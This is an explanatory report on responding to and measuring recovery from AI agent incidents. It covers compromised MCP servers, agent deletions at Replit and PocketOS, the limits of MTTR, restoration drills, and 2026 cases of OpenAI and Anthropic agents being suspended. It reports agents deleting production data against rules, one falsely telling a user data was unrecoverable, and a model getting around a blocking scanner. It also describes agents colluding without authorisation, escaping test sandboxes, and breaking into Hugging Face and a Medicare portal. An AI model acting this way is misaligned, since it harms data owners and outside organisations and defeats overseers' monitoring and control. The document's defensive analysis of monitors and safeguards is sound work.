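This runbook assumes that the retailer has a list of every agent and computer that uses the server. Without that list, responders have to start by searching for them.

1. **Disconnect the server everywhere.** The engineer blocks it at the gateway, removes it from every agent's configuration and stops local copies without deleting them. If the server is merely faulty, the gateway can refuse new tool calls but let through requests to check or cancel background tasks. If it may be malicious, the engineer blocks everything.
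2. **Revoke its tokens at the services that issued them.** This covers the agents' access and refresh tokens for the server, and the server's own keys for mail, payments and data. The engineer then tries each old credential to confirm that the service rejects it.
3. **Preserve the message logs.** The engineer copies the logs of the clients, the gateway, the server and the services behind it, along with the last tool list and the installed package. Results of background tasks come first, because the server may delete them after a set time.
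4. **List every action since the last known good version.** If staff never verified a version, the list starts with the first use of the server. It includes calls to "read-only" tools, and the engineer checks calls without a recorded outcome at the service concerned.
5. **Repair the effects.** Staff reverse the changes they can reverse and compensate for the others. They also close any transactions, browsers or baskets that the server left open.
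6. **Reconnect a pinned version with reduced permissions.** For a local server, the engineer fixes the exact version and its checksum and turns off automatic updates. For a remote server, the client stores the approved tool list and disconnects if it changes. New tokens allow only what the agent needs.

Step 6 also needs a limit at the authorisation server. When an MCP server rejects a call for lack of permission, a client acting for a user should normally request broader permissions and try again. A user who clicks "approve" could restore the permissions the engineer has just removed, so the authorisation server should refuse such requests until the incident commander lifts the restriction.

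### Asana, June 2025

Asana, which makes software for managing teamwork, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. A bug in it could show users data from other organisations, including project details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers.

Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the server down the same day, according to the company notice that UpGuard quotes, but Lyons, in The Register, dates the shutdown to 5 June. Asana told customers on 16 June, and the server was back online on 17 June, according to a status update reported in Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). The security vendor Adversa AI says customers had to reconnect manually.

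The first step worked well because Asana ran the only copy of the server, so shutting it down disconnected everyone. Customers could do little before 16 June because they did not know about the bug.

Step 4 would have been harder. UpGuard writes that the bug appears to have been present from the first release, so there was no unaffected version and a customer would have had to review everything since 1 May. On 16 June, a customer that kept its logs for 30 days would have had no logs from before 17 May.

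Asana asked customers to look through their logs and AI-generated material and report any data that was not theirs. This could locate some of the copies, but it could not undo the fact that somebody had read them. Customers also could not pin a version of the server, because Asana decided which code ran on it. They could choose only whether to reconnect and how much access to grant.

The service returned 13 days after discovery and 47 days after the faulty release. Recovery from the first actual exposure took somewhere between those two lengths of time, or longer if correcting customers' records continued past 17 June.

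### postmark-mcp, September 2025

The package postmark-mcp posed as a connector for Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that a developer uploaded it to npm, a public software registry, on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, secretly sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. The company Koi Security discovered this, and a public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September.

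The package had been downloaded 1,643 times by the time it was removed from npm, according to Paubox. Its removal left installed copies in place, so each company had to find and uninstall its own, and the incident had no single moment of shutdown. There is no restoration date either, because Postmark had nothing to do with the package and its official API was never affected.

Step 2 of the runbook is too narrow for this case. Revoking the server's Postmark key would stop further emails, but the emails already copied may have contained passwords or login links. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advises users to replace any credentials ever sent through the package.

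The agent's own log would not have helped much with step 4. The server added the blind copy after receiving the agent's request, so the log could show an ordinary email to the right customer. Snyk tells users to search the mail logs for copies to the attacker's domain. The runbook therefore includes collecting logs from the services behind the server as well as from the client.

Step 6 also needs care because returning to version 1.0.15 after the attack would mean trusting the same developer again, although pinning that version beforehand would have kept out the malicious code. Postmark noted that the package had built trust over 15 versions, but by ThaiCERT's dates that took about two days, so the number of earlier releases was poor evidence of reliability. A rule to install only versions that are at least 14 days old would have worked better here, since the warning came nine days after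 the malicious release.

Installing a package from the right company does not rule out infection. In November 2025 a self-spreading program infected the genuine MCP package of Postman, which makes tools for testing APIs. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that the infected package stole credentials, published them on GitHub and set up a way to keep its access there. It could also delete the user's home directory. After such an infection, staff have to isolate the whole computer, replace every credential stored on it and check the user's GitHub account for automated jobs that nobody in the organization created.

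## Case reports of deleted data, and what time to recovery measures

The Asana and postmark-mcp incidents were leaks, which can't be undone once someone has read the data. Published cases of deletion are more informative about recovery, because deleted data can be fully restored if someone finds a surviving copy. But the recovery times in these cases depend heavily on what the writer counts as recovered.

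### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a company that runs a community for entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he described in a series of posts on X how Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) adds the explanation given by Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis. The order of events was as follows:

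1. The agent deleted the database, which it later described as "a catastrophic error in judgment".
2. It told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible.
3. That was false. Replit had checkpoints, which are saved earlier states, and these made it possible to reverse the deletion.
4. Replit changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation and gives users more accurate information about restoring data.

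This account includes no clock times, so it can't be used to measure time to recovery. It does show that an agent can delay recovery by leading a user to believe that the data is gone, because the user may then start rebuilding it by hand while an intact copy exists. Staff should therefore look up the available backups in a list they wrote beforehand, and treat anything the agent writes about backups as unverified.

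An agent's own report of a deletion can also help with recovery. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, he returned to a note in which Claude admitted accidentally deleting his current syllabus and a set of class notes. Claude also asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, and he did.

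### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with the cloud provider Railway, and both companies published first-hand accounts of the deletion. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the incident was still going on. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway after the data was recovered. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

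| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hits a credential mismatch in the test environment. It finds an API token in an unrelated file and uses it to delete a storage volume. The volume holds the production database and its backups. By Crane's account, this takes nine seconds. |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X |
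| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to pick up cars, and the rental companies have no record of who they are |
| Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup. Railway still cannot say whether it can recover anything newer. |
| Monday 27 April | Crane reports that Railway has recovered the data |

News reports disagree about the recovery. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that the systems were offline for more than 30 hours. Crane's post does not support this. The 30 hours in it refer to his wait for an answer from Railway, and he describes his customers as operational, with large gaps in their data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the three months of data since the old backup as permanently lost. That matched what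 Crane knew on Saturday, but Railway recovered the data on Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message confirming the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane's confirmation is good evidence because he had just attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers.

The two accounts of the backups can be reconciled. Crane complained that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one deletion removed both. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, and the agent's call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not specify which copy Railway's engineers used. Crane evidently did not know that another copy might exist, and Railway did not tell him for over a day.

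Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the tool call. The evidence about the command and the token's permissions is stronger, because both companies describe them the same way.

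### Four times for one incident

With these dates, PocketOS has at least four different times, all counted from the deletion:

| Measure | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to contain | The deletion ends | 9 seconds |
| Time to detect | Crane alerts Railway | Under 10 minutes |
| Time to resume service | Customers can work with the three-month-old backup | At most a little over 30 hours |
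| Time to restore data | Railway reports that it has the data | 54 to 84 hours |

The last row gives a range because the times are imprecise. The range assumes that "afternoon" means between noon and 6 p.m. on Friday, and that Railway's message could have arrived at any time on Monday.

The loss stopped growing after nine seconds because the agent had finished deleting the volume, not because anyone had contained it. Crane raised the alarm several minutes later. If containment means that the agent could do no more damage, time to contain should be measured up to when somebody revoked the token, and neither company has published that time.

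Even the longest figure probably understates the time to full recovery. From Saturday at the latest, customers had been entering new bookings into a database built on the old backup, and Crane had been helping them reconstruct missing ones from payment records, calendars and emails. The Friday database that Railway returned cannot have contained that work. Somebody would have had to merge the two databases, and the time to recover runs until the merged records are correct.

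So PocketOS could truthfully report either that it was back in about 30 hours or that recovery took about three days. A company comparing providers would draw different conclusions from the two figures.

### A television season, October 2026

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited material was gone and postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

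TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A spokesman first blamed a technical failure. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then ruled out an AI agent "acting independently" and called Mastiff's failed backup the main problem. At about 3 p.m. TV4 announced that its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff was responsible, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (2026) quotes Lindqvist as saying more bluntly, "It is not true."

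Human and agent errors can coincide, for instance when a person gives an agent permission to delete the only copy of something. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. The case should be left out of any count of agent incidents because only the deletion and the failed backup are confirmed, not the agent's part in them.

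The reported deletion of a full season of a Swedish TV show is still a useful case of partial recovery, because the raw footage survived and the show can be edited again from scratch. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The premiere will be at least 40 days late.

### The recovery point

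At first, PocketOS could restore its data only to a recovery point about three months before the deletion, so every reservation and new customer since January was missing. After Railway's recovery, the recovery point was presumably close to the time of the deletion. For the television season, the recovery point was the day before editing began.

Companies usually set separate targets for how soon a service must return and for how much recent data they can afford to lose. The two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that the retailer from the earlier sections takes 50 orders an hour and its agent deletes the order database at 17:00. Staff have two copies:

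| | Copy made at 02:00 | Copy updated every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Orders missed while the shop is down | 17 | 150 |
| Existing orders lost | 750 | At most about 4 |

Restoring from the first copy brings the shop back nine times as fast but loses 750 orders that customers have already placed. Those customers will expect their parcels, and the retailer no longer knows who they are or what they bought. The slower restoration keeps the shop closed for three hours, but customers can come back in the evening. The slower restoration is much better here, although it would rank last on time to recovery alone.

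Staff can sometimes combine the copies by reopening on the old one and adding the newer data when it arrives, as PocketOS in effect did. This works best if they mark every record created before then. Otherwise the merge can produce two orders with the same number, or overwrite a correction with the error it replaced.

Slow detection also moves the recovery point back. A deletion is obvious, but if an agent enters wrong prices for six weeks before anyone notices, six weeks of backups will contain wrong prices, and the last clean copy will be from before the first error. In the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied, the longest silent incident lasted 60 days. An organisation that kept backups for 30 days would have had no clean copy left when it discovered such an error.

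### Why the mean misleads

Companies often summarise their incidents with one number, the mean time to recovery (MTTR). Suppose a company had five incidents this year, with recovery times of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 30 hours. The mean is 34.5 / 5 = 6.9 hours, although four of the five recoveries took two hours or less. The median is 1 hour.

Next year the company has the same five incidents and ten trivial ones of half an hour each. The mean falls from 6.9 hours to 39.5 / 15 = 2.6 hours. This looks like a 62% improvement, but staff handled the original five exactly as before and spent five more hours on incidents overall. The median is also misleading here, because it falls from 1 hour to half an hour.

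The mean can also mislead in the other direction, by rising when the company has improved. If the company prevents the four short incidents but still has the long one, its mean recovery time rises to 30 hours, more than four times as long as before.

Using agents makes such shifts in the mix of incidents likely. A new alert for odd tool calls will reveal many small incidents that nobody recorded before, and mean time to recovery will fall even if staff respond no faster. This problem goes away if the company compares only incidents of the same kind, such as deletions in production, and reports the number of incidents next to the time.

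### How many incidents it takes to see an improvement

Even with a constant mix of incidents, chance can hide a real improvement. Davidovič tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), using incident records from three companies. His simulation drew two groups of incidents from one company's distribution, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the groups' mean durations. He repeated this many times to measure how often the comparison showed the known improvement.

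Mean time to recovery (MTTR) often failed to show the improvement. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results, in which the improved group had the longer mean in 38% of the runs for company A, 40% for company B and 20% for company C. The rate was lower for company C because it had far more incidents. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the 2019 incident counts as 173 for company A, 103 for B and 609 for C. A company that bought a tool that shortened its incidents could easily see its MTTR rise and cancel the contract.

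The cause is the shape of the data. Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so the mean depends largely on which group happens to get the long ones. Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile did not work well either. The geometric mean did, but only with 500 incidents or more. (It is the nth root of the product of n durations, and extreme values affect it less.)

*Measuring Incident Duration* reran the simulation with a stricter test and a distribution modelled on company B. In this distribution, half of all incidents end within 70 minutes and 95% within about nine hours. The analysis counted an improvement as detected if the geometric mean fell and the difference was statistically significant.

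| Incidents in each group | True reduction in duration | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of records before a change and 40 years after it to confirm a 10% reduction. It could confirm a 50% reduction within two years.

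An approximate formula gives nearly the same results for other cases. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the durations and r is the true reduction, then detecting it 95% of the time at the usual 5% significance level takes about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 1.645)² / [ln(1 − r)]²

incidents in each group. With the simulation's σ of 1.25, this is about 3,700 for a reduction of 10% and 85 for a reduction of 50%. An organisation with ten serious agent incidents before a change and ten after it could reliably detect only a reduction of almost 90%, if its incidents are as variable as company B's. Most organisations will have fewer than ten.

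In March 2022, the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) held 1,856 public reports on software failures from 610 organisations. The incidents' durations were as skewed as those at Davidovič's companies. The first VOID report, quoted in ITOps Times, concluded that averages of duration are "inherently too noisy to be measures of success for incident response".

By 2022, the collection had grown to nearly 10,000 reports and also recorded severity (VOID, 2022). Verica then recommended retiring MTTR, partly because it had found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. The lack of correlation surprised Nash, who created the database. Some people had told her that longer incidents were worse, while others expected a company to put everyone on a severe incident and end it quickly. If both are partly right, the effects could cancel out. Companies also chose which reports to publish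 and what durations to state, which could obscure a real relationship.

*Measuring Incident Duration* accepts that the mean duration is misleading but argues against discarding the data. A single organisation can detect a fall of 50% or more in incident duration, and smaller differences become detectable when many organisations pool their records. Eighty organisations would collect as much data in one year as a single organisation would in 80 years. The paper suggests that pooling is why the DORA surveys of software teams, which had 3,000 respondents in 2024, can find meaningful correlations with recovery time.

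That seems the right position for agents as well. Each incident's times are worth recording, since they show where the hours went and could one day be pooled, but a handful of them aren't worth averaging into a yearly target. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, a talk on rare events such as incidents, de Vesine and Luck warn that MTTR also creates perverse incentives. Staff under pressure to lower it can close an incident early or open many small ones.

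### What faster detection saves

Recovery time also leaves out how much damage there is to repair. For an agent that keeps making harmful changes at a steady rate, the number of changes is

changes = rate × (time until someone notices + time from then until the agent stops)

Suppose an agent writes a wrong value to a database every two seconds. An alert goes off after ten minutes, and staff need another five to stop the agent. By then, the agent has run for 900 seconds and made 450 changes.

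| Improvement | Harmful changes |
|---|---|
| None | 450 |
| Staff stop the agent in half the time | 375 |
| The alert goes off in half the time | 300 |
| A limit of one write every ten seconds | 90 |
| Staff restore the data twice as fast | 450 |

Faster restoration doesn't reduce the 450 harmful changes, because it begins after the last one. Faster detection can shorten restoration by leaving fewer records to correct. If a person needs two minutes to check and correct each record, 450 changes take 15 hours of work and 300 take 10.

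The limit on writes helps the most here, and it works at night when no one is watching. It also slows the agent's legitimate work to a fifth of its normal speed. A limit that applies only to deletions, or only to production data, would slow that work less.

Many deletions finish too quickly for any of these times to matter. Claude Code allegedly needed only 103 seconds to delete 48,000 files, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. An alert after ten minutes would have come more than eight minutes after the deletion ended. At PocketOS, a single API call deleted the data, so a limit on the number of calls would not have helped.

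The useful safeguard in such cases is a delay before the deletion becomes final. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes and could have undone it under the new rule.

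A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion is still too short for a deletion on a Friday afternoon. If the agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on Friday and nobody looks at the system until 9:00 on Monday, 65 hours have passed and the data is gone. The delay should be longer than the longest period a deletion could go unnoticed, including public holidays. The agent's credentials also must not allow it to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted data.

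### Better measures

The median and a high percentile summarise a company's recovery times better than the mean does, provided that the company also lists its longest incidents individually. In the example with 15 incidents, the 90th percentile is 2 hours, so a report with only that figure would omit the 30-hour incident. Percentiles describe past recovery times well enough, but Davidovič's results suggest that they are unreliable evidence of a trend.

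A more direct measure of containment is the share of incidents that staff or automatic controls stopped before the first irreversible effect. The company has to decide beforehand which effects count as irreversible, such as a sent email, a bank transfer or a deletion without a surviving copy. In IT Brew's article, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a software company that sells a tool for returning files, databases and configurations to an earlier snapshot, warns that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

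The share of incidents that staff stop in time is imprecise when there are few incidents. If staff stopped six of eight, the share is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. Studying the two failures is more useful than studying the percentage.

The share of data restored would distinguish the cases in this section much better than recovery time does. PocketOS eventually got everything back, according to Railway. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. The share also depends on what a company counts. Raw footage normally takes up far more storage than finished episodes, so Mastiff could have kept most of its bytes and lost all of its editing. Counting orders, bookings or days of work gives a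 better measure of the loss than counting gigabytes.

### Restoration drills

Since real incidents are rare and differ from each other, most of what a company can learn about its recovery has to come from practice. In a restoration drill, staff restore real backups to a separate system and measure the result. For the retailer's order database, a monthly drill could go like this:

1. The engineer assumes that the agent has deleted everything its credentials allow it to delete, including any backups they reach.
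2. A colleague picks a moment in the past month at random. An engineer who did not set up the backups restores the database to that moment, with only the runbook for help.
3. The clock starts with the decision to restore and stops when the shop's software answers a fixed set of test queries correctly from the restored data.
4. The engineer compares the restored orders with the payment service's records. This gives the share of data restored and the actual recovery point.

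The assumption in step 1 is the most important part. At PocketOS, a monthly drill that used the volume's own backups would have succeeded every time until the agent deleted the volume. With step 1, the engineer would have found that the newest usable copy was three months old, or would have had to ask Railway about its disaster backups before the emergency. At Mastiff, any earlier attempt to restore the edit could have revealed the faulty backup, unless the backup broke only shortly before the deletion.

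Staff may need to restore more than the database. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann of the analyst firm Omdia also lists prompts, configuration data, service accounts and API keys. After an agent incident, staff will have just revoked many of those keys. A shop with a restored database still can't reopen until it can log in to its payment service, so the drill should include issuing new keys.

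Drill times are also easier to compare than incident times, because each drill repeats roughly the same task. If the standard deviation of their logarithms were 0.3 instead of 1.25, then by the formula above, about five drills before a change and five after it would be enough to detect a halving of recovery time. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are this small, so six or seven on each side would be safer. Monthly drills would supply that many in about a year.

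A drill starts when someone already knows that data is missing and has decided to restore it. The measured time therefore excludes detecting the loss, waiting for a provider to answer, and any delay from believing an agent that wrongly reports the data as unrecoverable. A real recovery is likely to take at least as long as the drill.

### What case reports leave open

The PocketOS case shows that an agent can run a destructive command despite explicit rules against it, and that a token created for managing domain names can delete a database. Collecting more such cases won't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and deleted nothing.

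Suppose ten deletions become public in a year in which agents worked on production data in a million sessions. The deletion rate would be 1 in 100,000 sessions if every deletion became public, but 1 in 1,000 if only one in a hundred did. Both the actual number of sessions and the share of deletions that become public are unknown, so the ten cases fit either rate.

The published cases are also unrepresentative. Crane wanted the industry to change and invited reporters to contact him, and Baude told his story as a warning. A company that restores a deleted table in five minutes has little reason to tell anyone, and one that loses a customer's data may have legal reasons to stay silent. We therefore can't use these reports to estimate typical recovery times or how often such incidents happen.

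Journalists also repeat errors when they compile earlier cases. The Tom's Hardware article about Baude lists the Swedish television season among previous deletions by agents. It includes the word "reportedly" but omits TV4's denial.

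## Case reports of AI laboratories suspending their own agents

AI companies run their own agents for research and to test new models. When one causes harm, the company can do more than PocketOS could. It can read everything the model wrote, search old sessions for similar behaviour and withdraw the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended agents in 2026 and published enough dates for readers to reconstruct most of each company's response.

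### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one task, it was told to post an experiment's results only to Slack, but it also published them on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked one of its actions, and the model pursued the same goal through steps that the scanner did not recognise. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model.

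OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub request, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already read it, and six later record submissions cite the model's method. OpenAI could not have rolled back this effect, however fast it responded.

Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use.
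- It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, which had been a weakness.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a false negative rate. The model also did not always misbehave again, and replays in which it behaved well cannot show whether the monitor would catch misbehavior. Even if the monitor had caught a serious misaligned action in each of 20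 replays, with no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 15% by the 3/n rule.

The severity ratings are debatable too. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented damage. A scale that accounts for what an agent could have reached, as Meghnagi and colleagues recommend, might have rated it higher.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing the post. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and was still tuning them to interrupt less, but did not say how often they had interrupted harmless work.

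This monitor covered internal use of the model. OpenAI did not monitor all of its capability evaluations, and on the day of the post its responders linked agents in one of these evaluations to a break-in at another company.

### Three incidents and their dates

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated the agents with a member of Redwood Research. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

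In June another OpenAI agent, while researching public spending on medicine, gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access.

The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report; Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*; and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026).

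| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | April |
| Discovery | By 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | By 12 August | 23–24 July |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Anthropic, in a review of old runs |
| Containment | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and blocked it on 20 July | No date published | Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
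| Affected organisation informed | 20 July | 10 September | From 27 July |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the Australian government | 30 July |
| Resumption | Other research in stages from July; this evaluation still disabled in late August | No separate pause reported | Evaluations running again by 31 August |

The first row depends on what counts as harmful. The agents had already taken over a software package service inside OpenAI on 26 June, so if damage to OpenAI itself counted, the measured time would start 15 days earlier.

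### Alarms that did not lead to a halt

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders correctly traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

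On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. This time they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They closed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. About a day later, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

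The response of 5 July included most of the steps a playbook would require, but it repaired the service without removing the agents' reason for attacking it. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. An agent with an apparently impossible task had a strong incentive to look for another way to pass. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The retailer's playbook requires an explanation of how the error happened before the agent returns, which would have been hard to provide on 7 July.

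The next alarm came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's secrets management service. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI believed it had shut down the remaining workloads of that model family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still running. A runbook for withdrawing a model therefore needs a list of every copy and variant in use, just as the runbook for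 an MCP server needs a list of every agent connected to it.

OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for alerts from its monitoring of the models' actions and written reasoning. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied to the security alarm of 19 July, the agents would have stopped at 12:33, more than two hours before they read the secrets. The rule would also have changed the decision of 27 June, because staff knew that alarm was genuine.

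OpenAI claims, perhaps correctly, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The duty to pause is probably a more valuable improvement than better monitoring, because the alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and changed nothing.

### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face is the only organisation known to have detected the agents' intrusion into its systems itself. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations its agents had affected, and neither had noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The Australian investigation will also examine why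 government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

An operator can't count on victims to report its agent, but routine checks did not uncover these incidents either. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it started after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's own alarm of 19 July might eventually have led to the same reviews, but Hugging Face had already detected its intruder, and the two companies identified it by matching their evidence.

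The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, although the evidence was in its records all along. Once Anthropic began to search, it found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs by the next day. A company that runs agents should search its own logs whenever another company reports a new kind of failure, even if none of its own alarms has gone off.

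OpenAI said its wider review cost more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 dedicated processors to search 50 petabytes of data.

Sometimes an outsider contains an incident before the operator knows about it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic learned of the incident only in its July review.

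Notification times varied widely. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days after recording the incident internally. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the hearing that it is better to inform those affected even with partial information.

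The email then went to an inbox for vulnerability reports from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff first saw it at 2:12 p.m. the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. A playbook should tell staff to phone a named person at the affected organisation and keep trying until someone confirms they received the message. It should also specify who checks the company's own inbox for such warnings, and how often.

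### Single actions and whole sequences

The permission classifiers described earlier judge each tool call before it runs. OpenAI argues that this is not enough for long-running agents, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The model that worked around the scanner is an example. A monitor that sees the blocked attempt and the later steps together is more likely to recognise what the model is trying to do.

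The Hugging Face attack is a harder problem because the sequence was spread over many agents. One agent found credentials and passed them to others, which used them. A monitor that follows each agent separately would capture only parts of the sequence. OpenAI's planned escalation triggers therefore include unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

However, the same attack is evidence in favour of checking single actions. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI ran this check on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI gave no false positive rate. Since auto-review was not running in the evaluation, the result suggests that coverage was a bigger problem than the type of check. Anthropic reports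 a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Speed also matters in choosing between the two. An alert after half an hour would have come too late to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. At Hugging Face, the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from a single compromised program to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. An alert within 30 minutes and a decision within another 30 would have left most of that time to stop them. An agent that can make irreversible changes and work for hours needs both kinds of check. When Anthropic's new classifier for its test environments detects an attempt to break out, it blocks the tool call, halts the task and alerts a person.

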